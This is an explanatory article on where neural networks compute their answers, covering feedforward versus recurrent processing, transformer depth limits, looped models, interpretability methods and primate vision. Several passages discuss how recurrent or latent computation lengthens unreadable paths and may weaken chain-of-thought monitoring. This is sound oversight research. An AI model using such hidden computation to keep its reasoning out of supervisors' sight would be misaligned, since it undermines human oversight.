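# Where a neural network computes its answer: the first feedforward pass or later recurrent processing

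## What counts as a feedforward pass, a loop and a decisive step

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small calculations of the same kind. For example, it might take the brightness values of a photograph and produce a score for "dog" and a score for "cat". Each calculation is done by a unit, which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that the units produce for a given input are called activations. Units that work in parallel on the same incoming numbers form a layer.

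In the simplest neural networks, a signal passes through each layer once, from input to output. This is a feedforward pass. Other networks are recurrent, meaning they feed the result of a computation back into the same computation. The visual cortex of primates is recurrent, since most of the connections between its areas run in both directions. A chatbot is recurrent in a less direct way, because every word it produces becomes part of its next input. In both systems, the question is whether the first pass already determines the answer or whether later passes are needed to compute it. Neuroscientists ask this to learn what the feedback connections are for. The question also has practical importance for language models, because people who supervise them read their written reasoning, and they learn less from it if the model had computed its answer before it began writing.

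### Unrolling a loop

The line between the two kinds of network is easy to blur, as van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, show with a network of three stages. In its feedforward form, with x for the input and a1, a2 and a3 for the activations of the stages, it computes

a1 = F1(x), a2 = F2(a1), a3 = F3(a2).

Now add two sorts of wiring. Lateral connections carry a stage's output back into the same stage, and feedback connections carry it to an earlier stage. Both deliver their signal one time step late, so at step t the network computes

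a1(t) = F1(x, a1(t−1), a2(t−1))
a2(t) = F2(a1(t), a2(t−1), a3(t−1))
a3(t) = F3(a2(t), a3(t−1)).

Write h(t) for the three stages together and this shrinks to h(t) = f(h(t−1), x). At the first step there is nothing yet to feed back, and the network makes an ordinary feedforward pass. After three steps its state is

h(3) = f(f(f(h(0), x), x), x),

and that expression contains no loop. It describes a feedforward network of nine stages in which every third stage uses the same weights, with some extra connections that skip over stages. Rewriting a recurrent network in this way is called unrolling, and it works for any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps. (The same equivalence drives an argument about consciousness.)

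Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue that feedforward networks are a special case of recurrent ones, because setting the weights of all lateral and feedback connections to zero turns a recurrent network into a feedforward one. They also point out that an unrolled network may be impossible to build. A recurrent network reuses one set of connections, but its unrolled version needs a separate copy for each step, and space in a brain is limited. Engineers cannot fold every deep feedforward network back into a small recurrent one either, because folding requires a function that does something useful when the network applies it repeatedly.

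The equivalence holds for what a network computes, but not for its size, wiring or running time. It is still useful for locating an answer, because it lets us treat any finite run of a network as a chain of steps. Asking whether the answer appears during the first pass or later then means asking how far along the chain it appears.

Late activity in a brain area does not by itself show feedback, because biological neurons take time to respond even without a loop. Charges have to move and ion channels have to open, so even a purely feedforward circuit of real neurons would change gradually from its first response to its last.

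### Why a transformer has no way down except through text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically thousands long. The vector at each position, called the residual stream, passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Within a layer, a small feedforward network processes each position separately, while attention brings in information from other positions. In a text-generating model, attention can use only the current and earlier positions. Each position has a key, which is a set of numbers that determines how relevant it is to a later position, and a value, which is the content it passes on. Later tokens cannot change earlier positions, so the software computes keys and values once and stores them. After the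 last layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Let r(ℓ, i) be the residual stream at position i after layer ℓ, with r(0, i) as the token's initial vector. Layer ℓ computes r(ℓ, j) using only the vectors r(ℓ−1, i) for positions i up to j. Every step along a path of influence therefore raises the layer number by exactly one, whether it stays at the same position or moves nine hundred tokens to the right. A longer prompt adds more paths from layer 0 to the top layer L, but each path still has L steps.

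The stored keys and values do not change this. They let later positions use results from earlier ones, but only within the same layer, so layer 3 at a later position cannot use a key that layer 12 computed.

Only the generated token carries information from the top layer back to the bottom. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes this route as a chain from the top vector to the token probabilities, then to the sampled token, then to the bottom vector of the next position. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. But each generated token starts another full pass, so a 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can apply up to 60,000 layers in sequence, on a path that passes through a single token 999 times.

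Tirosh and colleagues tested how much the limit matters by having models apply a series of reshufflings to five objects and give the final order. Each reshuffling acts on the result of the previous one, so a long series requires many sequential steps. A two-layer transformer solved series of up to six reshufflings but was at chance from twelve on, even with eight times the standard amount of training. The team then gave a model of the same depth an extra channel that carries its output probabilities, not just the sampled token, back to the bottom layer at the next position. Trained step by step for as long as the first model, it solved every length in its training range, up to sixteen. Another model, trained on the states of that one, got 96% right at length 32 and 65% at length 64.

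The limit is less strict than it sounds, because many problems that look sequential can be solved in parallel. For example, a network can find out whether a string of n digits contains an odd number of ones in about log₂ n layers, by comparing neighbouring digits in pairs in the first layer, pairs of pairs in the second, and so on. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) give this example in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* and count such shortcuts, together with the ability to look back over the whole text, among the reasons that transformers do so well.

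Mozer and colleagues also describe a mistake in ordinary language that they attribute to this limit. Given a story in which Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, gave advice on footwear for a river bank. When the user then asked about a cash machine, it said Fred was highly likely to find one there. Mozer and colleagues explain the mistake with earlier work by Lepori and colleagues, who found that in a smaller model the shallow layers held a mixture of both meanings at the word "bank" and only deep layers held the river meaning. If layer 6 resolves the word, then layers 1 to 5 at every later position have to run without the result. Newer models make this mistake much less often, so the example is better evidence about how information moves through the layers than about what current models get wrong. A repair experiment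 also supports this explanation. Some models work out the first half of a two-part question too late for the remaining layers to finish the second half. Biran and colleagues (2024), whom Tirosh and colleagues cite, corrected up to 66% of such failures by routing the late result back into an earlier layer.

A layer is a loose unit, since a big layer should arguably count for more than a small one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead count the elementary operations along the longest path through the network, where each operation takes at most two numbers. Adding up n numbers then takes about log₂ n rounds, because a machine can add them in pairs. A toy network with one input, two layers of four units and one output has a longest path of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 operations. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they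 find an upper bound of 11,662 operations at the greatest text length it accepts, and only 340 of those depend on the length of the text. The layer count is still a fair stand-in. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a closely related measure tracks the layer count well across open models, with a few exceptions such as Kimi-K3.

### The loops that artificial networks can have

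Recurrence comes in several forms, and they lengthen the path by very different amounts.

| Loop | What returns, and where | Longest path from input to output |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps in a vision network | Activations return to the same or an earlier stage while the image stays the same | Stages × time steps |
| Repeated layers | The output of a block of layers re-enters that block before any token appears | Layers in the block × repetitions, plus the layers outside it |
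| Latent steps | The top vector becomes the next input, in place of a token | Layers × latent steps |
| A state carried from token to token | A running summary passes to the next position, at the same layer or from the top layer to the bottom | Layers + tokens if it stays in its layer; layers × tokens if it drops to the bottom |
| Generated text | One sampled token becomes part of the next input | Layers × tokens, with a readable token after every pass |

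A looped transformer applies some or all of its layers repeatedly. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compare several in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*. Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers. Huginn repeats only a middle block, between opening layers that prepare the input and closing layers that produce the output, and feeds the prepared input in again at each round. Repetition makes the path longer, but with a fixed number of rounds the model still has a highest layer. As Mozer and colleagues stress, information that has to be updated at each new token still moves up through the layers until none are left.

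An exception is a looped model that saves memory by letting several rounds share one storage slot for keys and values. MBaert's LessWrong post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026) works through an example with ten rounds and five slots. Round 6 overwrites what round 1 stored, so round 1 at the next token reads a result from round 6 of the previous token. Information can then pass from a later round to an earlier one without going through the text, and the longest path grows with every token. Sheffield and colleagues agree about this variant.

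The point is somewhat urgent because of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Following a report in *The Information*, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI uses repeated layers in part of the model. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. MBaert objects that this leaves open how the model stores keys and values, and whether the figure refers to one token or a whole answer. In MBaert's own tests, with written reasoning switched off, Astra handled chains of calculation roughly three times as long as any other model tested could. This result is suggestive, but MBaert concedes that it doesn't reveal the architecture.

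Latent steps are the clearest case of a long hidden path. In COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of producing a token, so a thousand such steps are a thousand times as deep as a single pass. A state carried from token to token is harder to judge. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) describes the Feedback Transformer, which gives the lowest layer access to the highest-level results from earlier positions and so has a true path from top to bottom. Mamba, a widely used alternative to attention, also passes a hidden state from token to token, but it doesn't need to run as a loop. Its updates are simple enough to compute in parallel with only a little extra depth, so Sheffield and colleagues count it as a moderate increase.

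Some systems don't fit neatly into one row of the table. A text diffusion model, for example, starts from a noisy draft of a whole passage and cleans it up over repeated steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines a Google model of this type and compares its longest unreadable path with that of the corresponding ordinary model. It puts the path at 28.6 times as long if the intermediate states passed between steps count as unreadable, and 1.1 times as long if they count as something people can understand.

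### Four questions about an early stage

The decisive computation is the stage at which a network works its answer out, as opposed to the stages that only carry the answer to the output. Stated like that it sounds simple. But in a network without randomness the input already fixes the output before the first layer has run, so no answer is ever strictly undetermined halfway. What changes along the chain is the form in which the answer is present, and how much work remains to be done on it. Four questions about an early stage help to pin this down, and they can have four different answers:

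1. Is the answer decodable there, in the sense that an outside tool can read it from the activations?
2. If the network stopped there and had to respond at once, would it give the same answer?
3. If an experimenter alters the processing after that stage, does the answer change?
4. If nobody interferes, can the later processing reverse the answer?

Decodability is the weakest of these. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a small looped transformer on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward, then trained a probe (a small classifier that reads a piece of information from activations) at every round of the loop. The probes scored a perfect 1.0 at every round, but so did probes on the input before any round had run and probes on the model before it was trained on the task. The information was already in the input, so the probes' success doesn't show where the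 network computed anything.

Stopping early is a harder test, since the network itself has to produce the answer. It is easy to run on looped transformers, because the model's own output layers can turn the vector from any round into a prediction. Liu and colleagues treat the early rounds as weaker predictors of the same next token, and their figures for Huginn show that the effect of stopping early depends on the task. With 16 rounds instead of 32, its score on a multiple-choice science test stayed at 37.63%, though its answers to individual questions may have changed, while its score on a set of programming problems fell from 23.17% to 20.12%. A network can also fail this test even though the answer is present at a middle stage in some form, because it may not have been trained to produce output from there, whereas Ouro's training includes output after every round.

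On the third question, a ruined answer after disabling a layer is not evidence that the layer was decisive. Suppose a 40-layer model has worked out by layer 20 that the capital of France is Paris, and the remaining layers only pass this on. Disabling layer 40 may well ruin the answer, but disabling layer 1 may ruin it just as thoroughly, because the signal has to pass through every layer. The final conversion from vector to token probabilities is the extreme case. Scrambling it would ruin the answer to every question, yet its weights are the same for every question and contain nothing about this one. Layer 40 could be decisive, but only if the choice between Paris and some other city were still open in its input and settled in its output.

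Reversal concerns whether later processing changes an early answer when nobody intervenes in the network. Imagine that an early stage favours the eventual answer on 95 questions out of 100 and that later processing overturns it on the other five. Stopping early would nearly always give the same answer, but the network would not yet have committed itself, if commitment means the point after which further processing no longer changes the answer. The only way to find that point is to let the network run on, so in practice designers have to guess. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent vision model by Spoerer and colleagues that stops as soon as its uncertainty about an image falls below a set threshold. It needs only a few steps for many images and more for hard ones. Setting the threshold means guessing when further steps would no longer change the label. A stricter threshold gives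 higher average accuracy but requires more computation.

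## How researchers find where an answer is computed

Researchers use three kinds of experiment to answer the four questions. They read the activations at a stage to find out whether the answer is decodable there. They stop the network at that stage and take its output to find out whether it could already give the answer. They change the activations there and let the network run on to find out whether the answer depends on that stage. Stopping the network after each stage in turn also shows whether its answer reverses along the way. All of these methods can mislead, mostly in ways that researchers now understand.

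### Probes

A probe starts from labelled examples. The researcher runs the network on, say, 10,000 inputs, saves the activations h at one stage, and labels each saved vector with the fact of interest, such as the answer that the network went on to give. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those activations, squeezed into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ is a fixed function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. The share of correct predictions on inputs not used in training measures how decodable the fact is.

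In a language model, the fact may be encoded at any of hundreds of token positions. An attention probe learns a second set of weights, q, to score each position i. It turns the scores q·h(i) into shares that add up to one, uses those shares to average the activations h(i), and makes its prediction from the average. This helps find scattered information, but the result can mislead, because the probe can pick up the answer from text where the model has written it down. A researcher who wants to find when the model computed the answer therefore has to cut the text off at the point being tested.

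Researchers keep probes simple because a large probe could compute the answer itself. Given the digits of 47 and 38, it could learn to add the two numbers and output "85" at a stage where the network had not added anything. Even a linear probe can succeed for the wrong reason, as it did with the leaked information in Fatima's task, so researchers need to compare it with a probe on the raw input and another on an untrained network. If a linear probe fails, the answer may still be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

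A probe can also detect information that the network doesn't use. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) studied this in a small transformer trained on a numbers puzzle. The model gets six numbers and a target, then writes out a search, combining numbers and backing up from dead ends until it states an expression. Near the end of a search, linear probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the expression would be correct. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The team then pushed the activations along the probes' directions while the model worked. Pushing all 22 attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention, corrected 3 of 256 puzzles and made 7 correct answers wrong. A direction optimised for correct answers did little better,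 correcting 5 and making 3 wrong.

The model might still use a signal of being on the right track to determine when to back up, and pushing the signal up did change how often it backed up. But raising the signal doesn't in itself put the model on the right track.

### Lenses

A lens needs no labels, because it uses the model's own output step. At the end of a pass, a language model multiplies the last vector by an unembedding matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The logit lens applies the same step to a middle layer:

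logit lens(h) = W_U norm(h)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling of the vector. The result is a ranking of the tokens that the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, tries this on a 34-layer Gemma model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers give fillers such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" turn up after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

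The logit lens assumes that a middle layer encodes "spider" in the same way as the last layer does. Early layers often don't, and the lens then returns gibberish even if the word is present in some other form. The tuned lens corrects for this with a separate map at each layer:

tuned lens(h) = W_U norm(Ah + b)

Training chooses A and b so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This makes it harder to tell when the model computes an answer, because the tuned lens can learn to use clues that allow a good guess before the model has worked anything out. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output and miss the unspoken intermediate steps.

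The same paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which relies on the model's own sensitivities. Take the vector at layer ℓ, nudge one of its numbers slightly, and record how every number in the final vector moves, at the same token position and at later ones. Repeating this for each number in the vector gives a square table of sensitivities, called a Jacobian. The lens averages this table over positions and over a thousand prompts:

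J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ)h))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, the ranking is that of the logit lens. The averaging favours directions that make the model likely to say a word in general, now or later, over directions that do so in one particular sentence. On the spider prompt, *J-Space* finds "spiders" at the top of the list from layer 22 to layer 24, well before the logit lens picks up the word. (Anthropic's team used the lens to identify a small set of directions, the J-space, that carry what a model can report and reason with.)

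The lens works best for concepts that fit into a single token, and effects can cancel when it averages them across prompts. Suppose a nudge at layer 5 raises the score of "Italy" by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half. The average is zero, so the lens shows no effect even though the nudge changes the score on every prompt. Cancellation gets worse as the distance between the layer being read and the lens's target grows. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) found that a lens aimed at the final state of Ouro returned punctuation throughout the first three loops, while lenses aimed at the end of each loop returned meaningful words from the second loop on. An uninformative readout is therefore weak evidence that a stage is empty, unless the researcher has shown that the lens works over that distance.

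A lens, like a probe, shows only that information can be decoded. The Jacobian lens is built from causal effects, but it averages them over other prompts, so researchers still have to test whether the model uses the decoded word on the prompt being studied.

### Making the network answer early

In a network with several passes, researchers call it early exit when they send an early state straight to the output layers. In a language model that writes out its reasoning, the researcher cuts the text off, adds a phrase such as "The answer is", and records the next words as a forced answer. (Neuroscientists cannot stop a brain so neatly, but they can disrupt its later processing by showing a second image just after the first, a method called backward masking.)

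Researchers usually measure how often the network's early answer matches its final answer. They have to compare the answers item by item, because two sets of answers can both be 70% correct and still differ on 60% of the items. Chance matches inflate the figure. If a network has settled a share s of four-option questions by the early point and guesses evenly among the options on the rest, the agreement will be s + (1 − s)/4, so 70% agreement means that it has settled only 60% of the questions.

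Forcing a model to answer adds computation, because each token of "The answer is" triggers another full pass in which the model can work on the question afresh. A correct answer forced after ten tokens of reasoning may therefore not depend on those tokens at all. Researchers can check this by forcing an answer with no reasoning. The opposite error, in which the answer seems to be computed later than it was, arises when a network never learned to produce output from its middle stages.

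The choice of problems also matters. Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a probe for correctness to decide when a model should stop reasoning. They allowed 10,000 tokens per problem and, according to Nwadike and colleagues, excluded unfinished attempts from parts of their analysis. When Nwadike and colleagues reran the set-up with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, 56.7% of attempts exceeded the limit. Attempts that finish within the limit are probably on easier problems, so analysing only those could make answers seem to settle earlier than they usually do.

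### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation is the bluntest way to change the activations. The researcher overwrites some of them with zeros, with their average over many inputs, or with values from an unrelated input, and measures how far the score of the answer falls. Steering adds a chosen direction v with strength α,

h ← h + αv

and the researcher checks whether the answer changes in the expected way.

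Activation patching is more selective, because it changes only what differs between two inputs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but with the activations of one component replaced by those from the clean run.

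Let D be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised effect of the patch is

(D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted)

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. Say D is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.2 in the patched run. The effect is 4.2/7 = 0.6, and the model now prefers "Paris". If D had come out at −0.9, the effect would be 0.3 and the model would still prefer "Rome". An average effect of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the answers flipped.

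The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. It can rise even when a patch only breaks the model, because the damage weakens the model's strong preference for "Rome", which counts as progress towards "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend checking the two answers separately.

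Putting clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while putting corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that these tests can give different results. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting A alone is enough to break it. If the output needs just one of the two, no matter which, restoring A recovers the answer, but corrupting A does no harm because B still works. Someone who only corrupted single components would conclude that neither A nor B matters in the second circuit.

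In a plain feedforward pass, patching the complete state can't show where the answer is computed, because the complete state at any stage determines everything that follows. Swapping in the complete state from another input always produces that input's answer, whether the swap is at stage 1 or stage 40. To locate the computation, researchers have to swap only part of the state, such as one token position or the vector that a single layer adds. Even then, a patch at layer 20 may succeed because of computation in the previous nineteen layers. Swapping the complete state becomes informative if later passes receive the input again, because they can then use the original input to reverse the swap's effect.

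The result also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. To find where GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, recalls facts, Zhang and Nanda patched the small feedforward networks inside its layers, five layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they corrupted the subject of the sentence with random noise, as earlier work had done, but the peak almost disappeared when they replaced the subject with a similar one. They also varied the number of layers patched at once, and the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject. They suspect that the noise puts the model into a state unlike any it normally enters.

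Finding a fact in a model also doesn't reliably show where to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared patching results with attempts to edit facts by changing a model's weights. They found that the layers patching singled out were a poor guide to where an edit would work. This makes sense because an edit can succeed anywhere on the path to the output if it writes the new answer strongly enough to override the old one. Nwadike and colleagues later found a similar gap in their puzzle experiments, where the places they could read correctness most clearly gave them no reliable way to improve it.

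### States that no input would produce

Steering and patching can put a network into a state that no natural input would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds this across a wide range of methods, and mentions experiments that multiply a feature's strength by up to 15. This is often harmless because the unusual part of the state doesn't affect later layers. But it could also activate a pathway to the answer that the network never uses on natural inputs.

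Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such routes into four language models. The added routes are inactive on all the test prompts and become active only when an intervention pushes the activations out of their natural range. Because the researchers had built these routes themselves, they could switch them off to see which successful interventions depended on them.

Measuring how far an altered state lies from natural ones failed to identify interventions that used an added route. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, below the chance level of 0.5, so these interventions tended to look more natural than the others. A better test held later units within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test also became unreliable when every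 unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

Interventions found by optimisation are the most likely to mislead. Distributed alignment search, for example, trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the answer. On the pronoun task, when the added routes showed up as out-of-range activity in single units, 81 to 100% of the method's successes came mostly through those routes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range units. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, with about 30% on a grammar task when the search had to avoid the direction the model really uses. This evidence suggests that swapping in activations from real inputs is fairly safe, but that a direction found by optimisation needs a separate check.

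### Later layers that make up for damage

Ablation can make an important layer look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model contributed directly to the score of the model's answer on factual prompts. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more and made up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

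Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the ablated part's direct contribution

If an attention head contributes 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found this effect in models of several sizes and families, but it varied so much from token to token that they doubted it had a single explanation. A nontrivial part of it, possibly 30%, doesn't depend on later layers changing their output, because the model divides the final vector by its overall size before turning it into logits. Ablating a head usually makes that vector smaller, so the remaining contributions have more effect on the logits.

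Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a simpler account, in which no backup switches on. Some later units push against the answer all the time, in proportion to a signal from an earlier unit, and ablating the earlier unit releases the push. They write the later unit's contribution as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the earlier signal: 1 in a normal run, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Take own = 0.2 and γ = −0.6. The unit contributes −0.4 in a normal run and 0.2 after the ablation, so it seems to have come to the rescue, though it has followed the same rule throughout.

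They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well. The team had picked components linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the share with negative slopes may differ elsewhere. The straight line holds only between normal strength (λ = 1) and full reversal (λ = −1).

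Under either account, a stage may have produced the answer in the undisturbed run even if the answer survives that stage's removal. To address this, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) suggests removing the main components first and then testing which formerly weak ones have become important. Compensation is also usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda put it at about 70% of the lost effect in the Hydra experiments, so a careful ablation can still detect the remainder.

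### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. A network makes four passes, and the input feeds into each of them, as it does in Huginn. For 100 items, a researcher runs three tests on the state after pass 1 and compares the results with the network's final answers.

| Test after pass 1 | Result | What the result licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe to read the final answer | Correct on 90 items | The answer is decodable on 90 items |
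| Stop and take the network's output | Same as the final answer on 70 items | One pass is enough to produce the final answer on 70 items |
| Swap in the pass-1 state of an item with a different answer, then run on | Changes to the other item's answer on 40 items | The pass-1 state can determine the final answer on 40 items, even against the input |

Although the probe's score of 90 after pass 1 is the most impressive number, it supports the weakest claim. If a probe on the raw input scores 80, for instance, pass 1 has made only ten more items readable.

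The figure of 70 is more informative because it comes from the network's own output. On at least 20 items, the probe reads the final answer but the network would not yet output it. Either those items still needed later processing, or the output layers could not use the answer in the form it had. On 30 items, stopping early gives a different answer from the final one, which suggests that later processing changed it. The other 70 can't all be counted as commitments, because an answer could change in pass 2 and change back in pass 4. Stopping the network after passes 2 and 3 as well would show whether this happened.

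In the swap test, 60 items keep their original answer because the later passes rebuild it from the input. On at least 30 of these, the network had its final answer after one pass. For those items, pass 1 was sufficient but not necessary, as in the toy circuit that needs only one of A and B. The swap shows that the later passes can recompute the answer, but not that they determine it in a normal run. Without a swap, the state and the input agree, so the later passes may have nothing to correct.

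Two further tests would help. The researcher could swap in the state of a different item with the same answer, which should leave all 100 answers unchanged. If 15 change, the swap itself is disrupting the computation. The researcher could also keep the pass-1 state and give the later passes another item's input. Wang and Reid did something close to this with Huginn, which receives the input at every round. They ran it for 16 rounds and replaced the input partway through. The output changed to the new input's answer in all 30 cases, even when they replaced the input as late as round 12. The later rounds could therefore compute a different answer from the new input, whatever the state had held before.

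### Tests that together establish a decisive stage

To show that a stage is decisive, researchers need evidence from before and after it. Before the stage, a probe should do no better than it does on the raw input, and if researchers stop the network there, its output should match the final answer no more often than chance. After the stage, both tests should succeed on the same items.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the answer is absent, so it helps to also patch the values used to compute it. Suppose a model adds 47 and 38, and a researcher has found the part of the state that carries the 47. Before the model adds the numbers, replacing that part with one that carries 52 should change the answer from 85 to 90. Afterward, the same replacement should make no difference, but replacing the part that carries the sum should change the answer. The addition takes place where replacing the 47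 stops affecting the answer and replacing the sum begins to affect it.

The answer should then stay the same at every later stopping point, even when the researcher changes anything else that later stages receive, such as a fresh copy of the input. The researcher should patch activations from natural inputs in both directions and, as a control, swap activations between inputs that have the same answer. If removing what the stage adds doesn't change the answer, the researcher has to look for later components that compensate, and remove those too, before ruling the stage out.

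The decisive stage may differ from item to item, so researchers need the results for each item, not just the totals. In the constructed example, totals of 90, 70 and 40 could mean that 40 items pass all three tests or that none do.

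## The first sweep and later feedback in the primate brain

Neuroscientists can run only rough versions of these tests on a living brain. They can train probes on the activity of a few hundred recording sites, disturb later processing with a second image, or silence part of the cortex with a drug, but they can't save a monkey's entire neural state and load it into another trial. Studies of vision have come closest to separating an early answer from later revisions, because neuroscientists know the route from the eye to object recognition fairly well and can time activity along it to within about ten milliseconds.

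### The two-phase picture

In monkeys and humans, signals from the eyes enter the cortex at V1, an area at the back of the head. They then follow a route called the ventral stream through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), low on the side of the brain. A V1 neuron responds to something like an edge in one small patch of the image. A linear probe can identify an object at different positions and sizes from the pattern of activity across many IT neurons. Nearly as many connections run back along this route as forward.

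In *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996), Thorpe, Fize and Marlot showed people photographs for 20 ms each and asked them to respond if they saw an animal. Electrical activity at the scalp began to differ between animal and non-animal photographs about 150 ms after they appeared. *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* puts people's earliest responses at about 250 ms, and cites later experiments in which people's eyes moved selectively after only 100 to 120 ms. Recordings from IT fit this timing. According to *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, neurons there encode objects within 150 ms in a form that tolerates changes in size and position. A signal takes perhaps 10 to 15 ms to pass from one stage to the next, so there seemed to be time for little more than one pass up the ventral stream. Many researchers concluded that a feedforward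 pass is enough. *Beyond core object recognition* limits this claim to "core" recognition, which means identifying an object despite changes in its position, size or rotation, and treats hidden or crowded objects as a harder problem.

Lamme and Roelfsema (2000), in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, added a second phase. In their account, after a fast wave passes up through the visual areas, lateral and feedback connections change the activity of the same neurons. For example, a V1 neuron that responds to a short line at first fires in much the same way whether the line belongs to a shape or to its background. Some tens of milliseconds later, it fires more if the line belongs to the shape, information that the neuron's own small patch of the visual field could hardly provide.

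The two phases overlap, which weakens the argument from speed. Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly (2014), in *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, point out that an area can send signals back to the area below within about 10 ms of its own first response. IT begins to respond at 80 to 100 ms and the brain finishes categorising at around 150 ms, which leaves time for several short loops. Wyatte and colleagues distinguish these loops from attention, whose signals come from the frontal and parietal lobes and reach the early visual areas no earlier than 150 ms, and usually after 200 to 300 ms.

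Some of the evidence on feedback comes from studies that used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the cortex under a coil. Koivisto and colleagues found that people were worse at spotting animals when pulses hit V1 and V2 90 to 210 ms after the picture appeared. Camprodon and colleagues targeted V1 alone and found that pulses impaired performance at two times, 100 and 220 ms. The first feedforward sweep has already reached IT by 100 ms, so the early pulse may be disrupting feedback. It could also be disrupting late feedforward signals, because dim parts of an image reach the cortex after bright ones. Wyatte and colleagues doubt this second explanation for clear pictures, because the dim parts carry little of the information.

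Cooling a later area gives more direct evidence that feedback affects earlier ones. When Hupé and colleagues cooled V5, an area that processes motion, in monkeys, V1, V2 and V3 responded much more weakly to a moving bar, especially if the bar was faint. This shows that feedback amplifies early activity, but the experiment did not test whether the monkeys could recognise anything.

### Images that take longer to solve

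James DiCarlo's laboratory at MIT looked for pictures where feedback should matter most. The researchers showed 1,320 pictures, each containing one of ten kinds of object, to 88 people, two macaque monkeys and AlexNet, a feedforward vision network with eight layers. Each picture appeared for 100 ms, and after a short gap the viewer chose between two objects. The monkeys did far better than AlexNet on 266 pictures, which the team called challenge images, and about as well as AlexNet on 149, which it called control images. There was no visible difference between the two groups of images.

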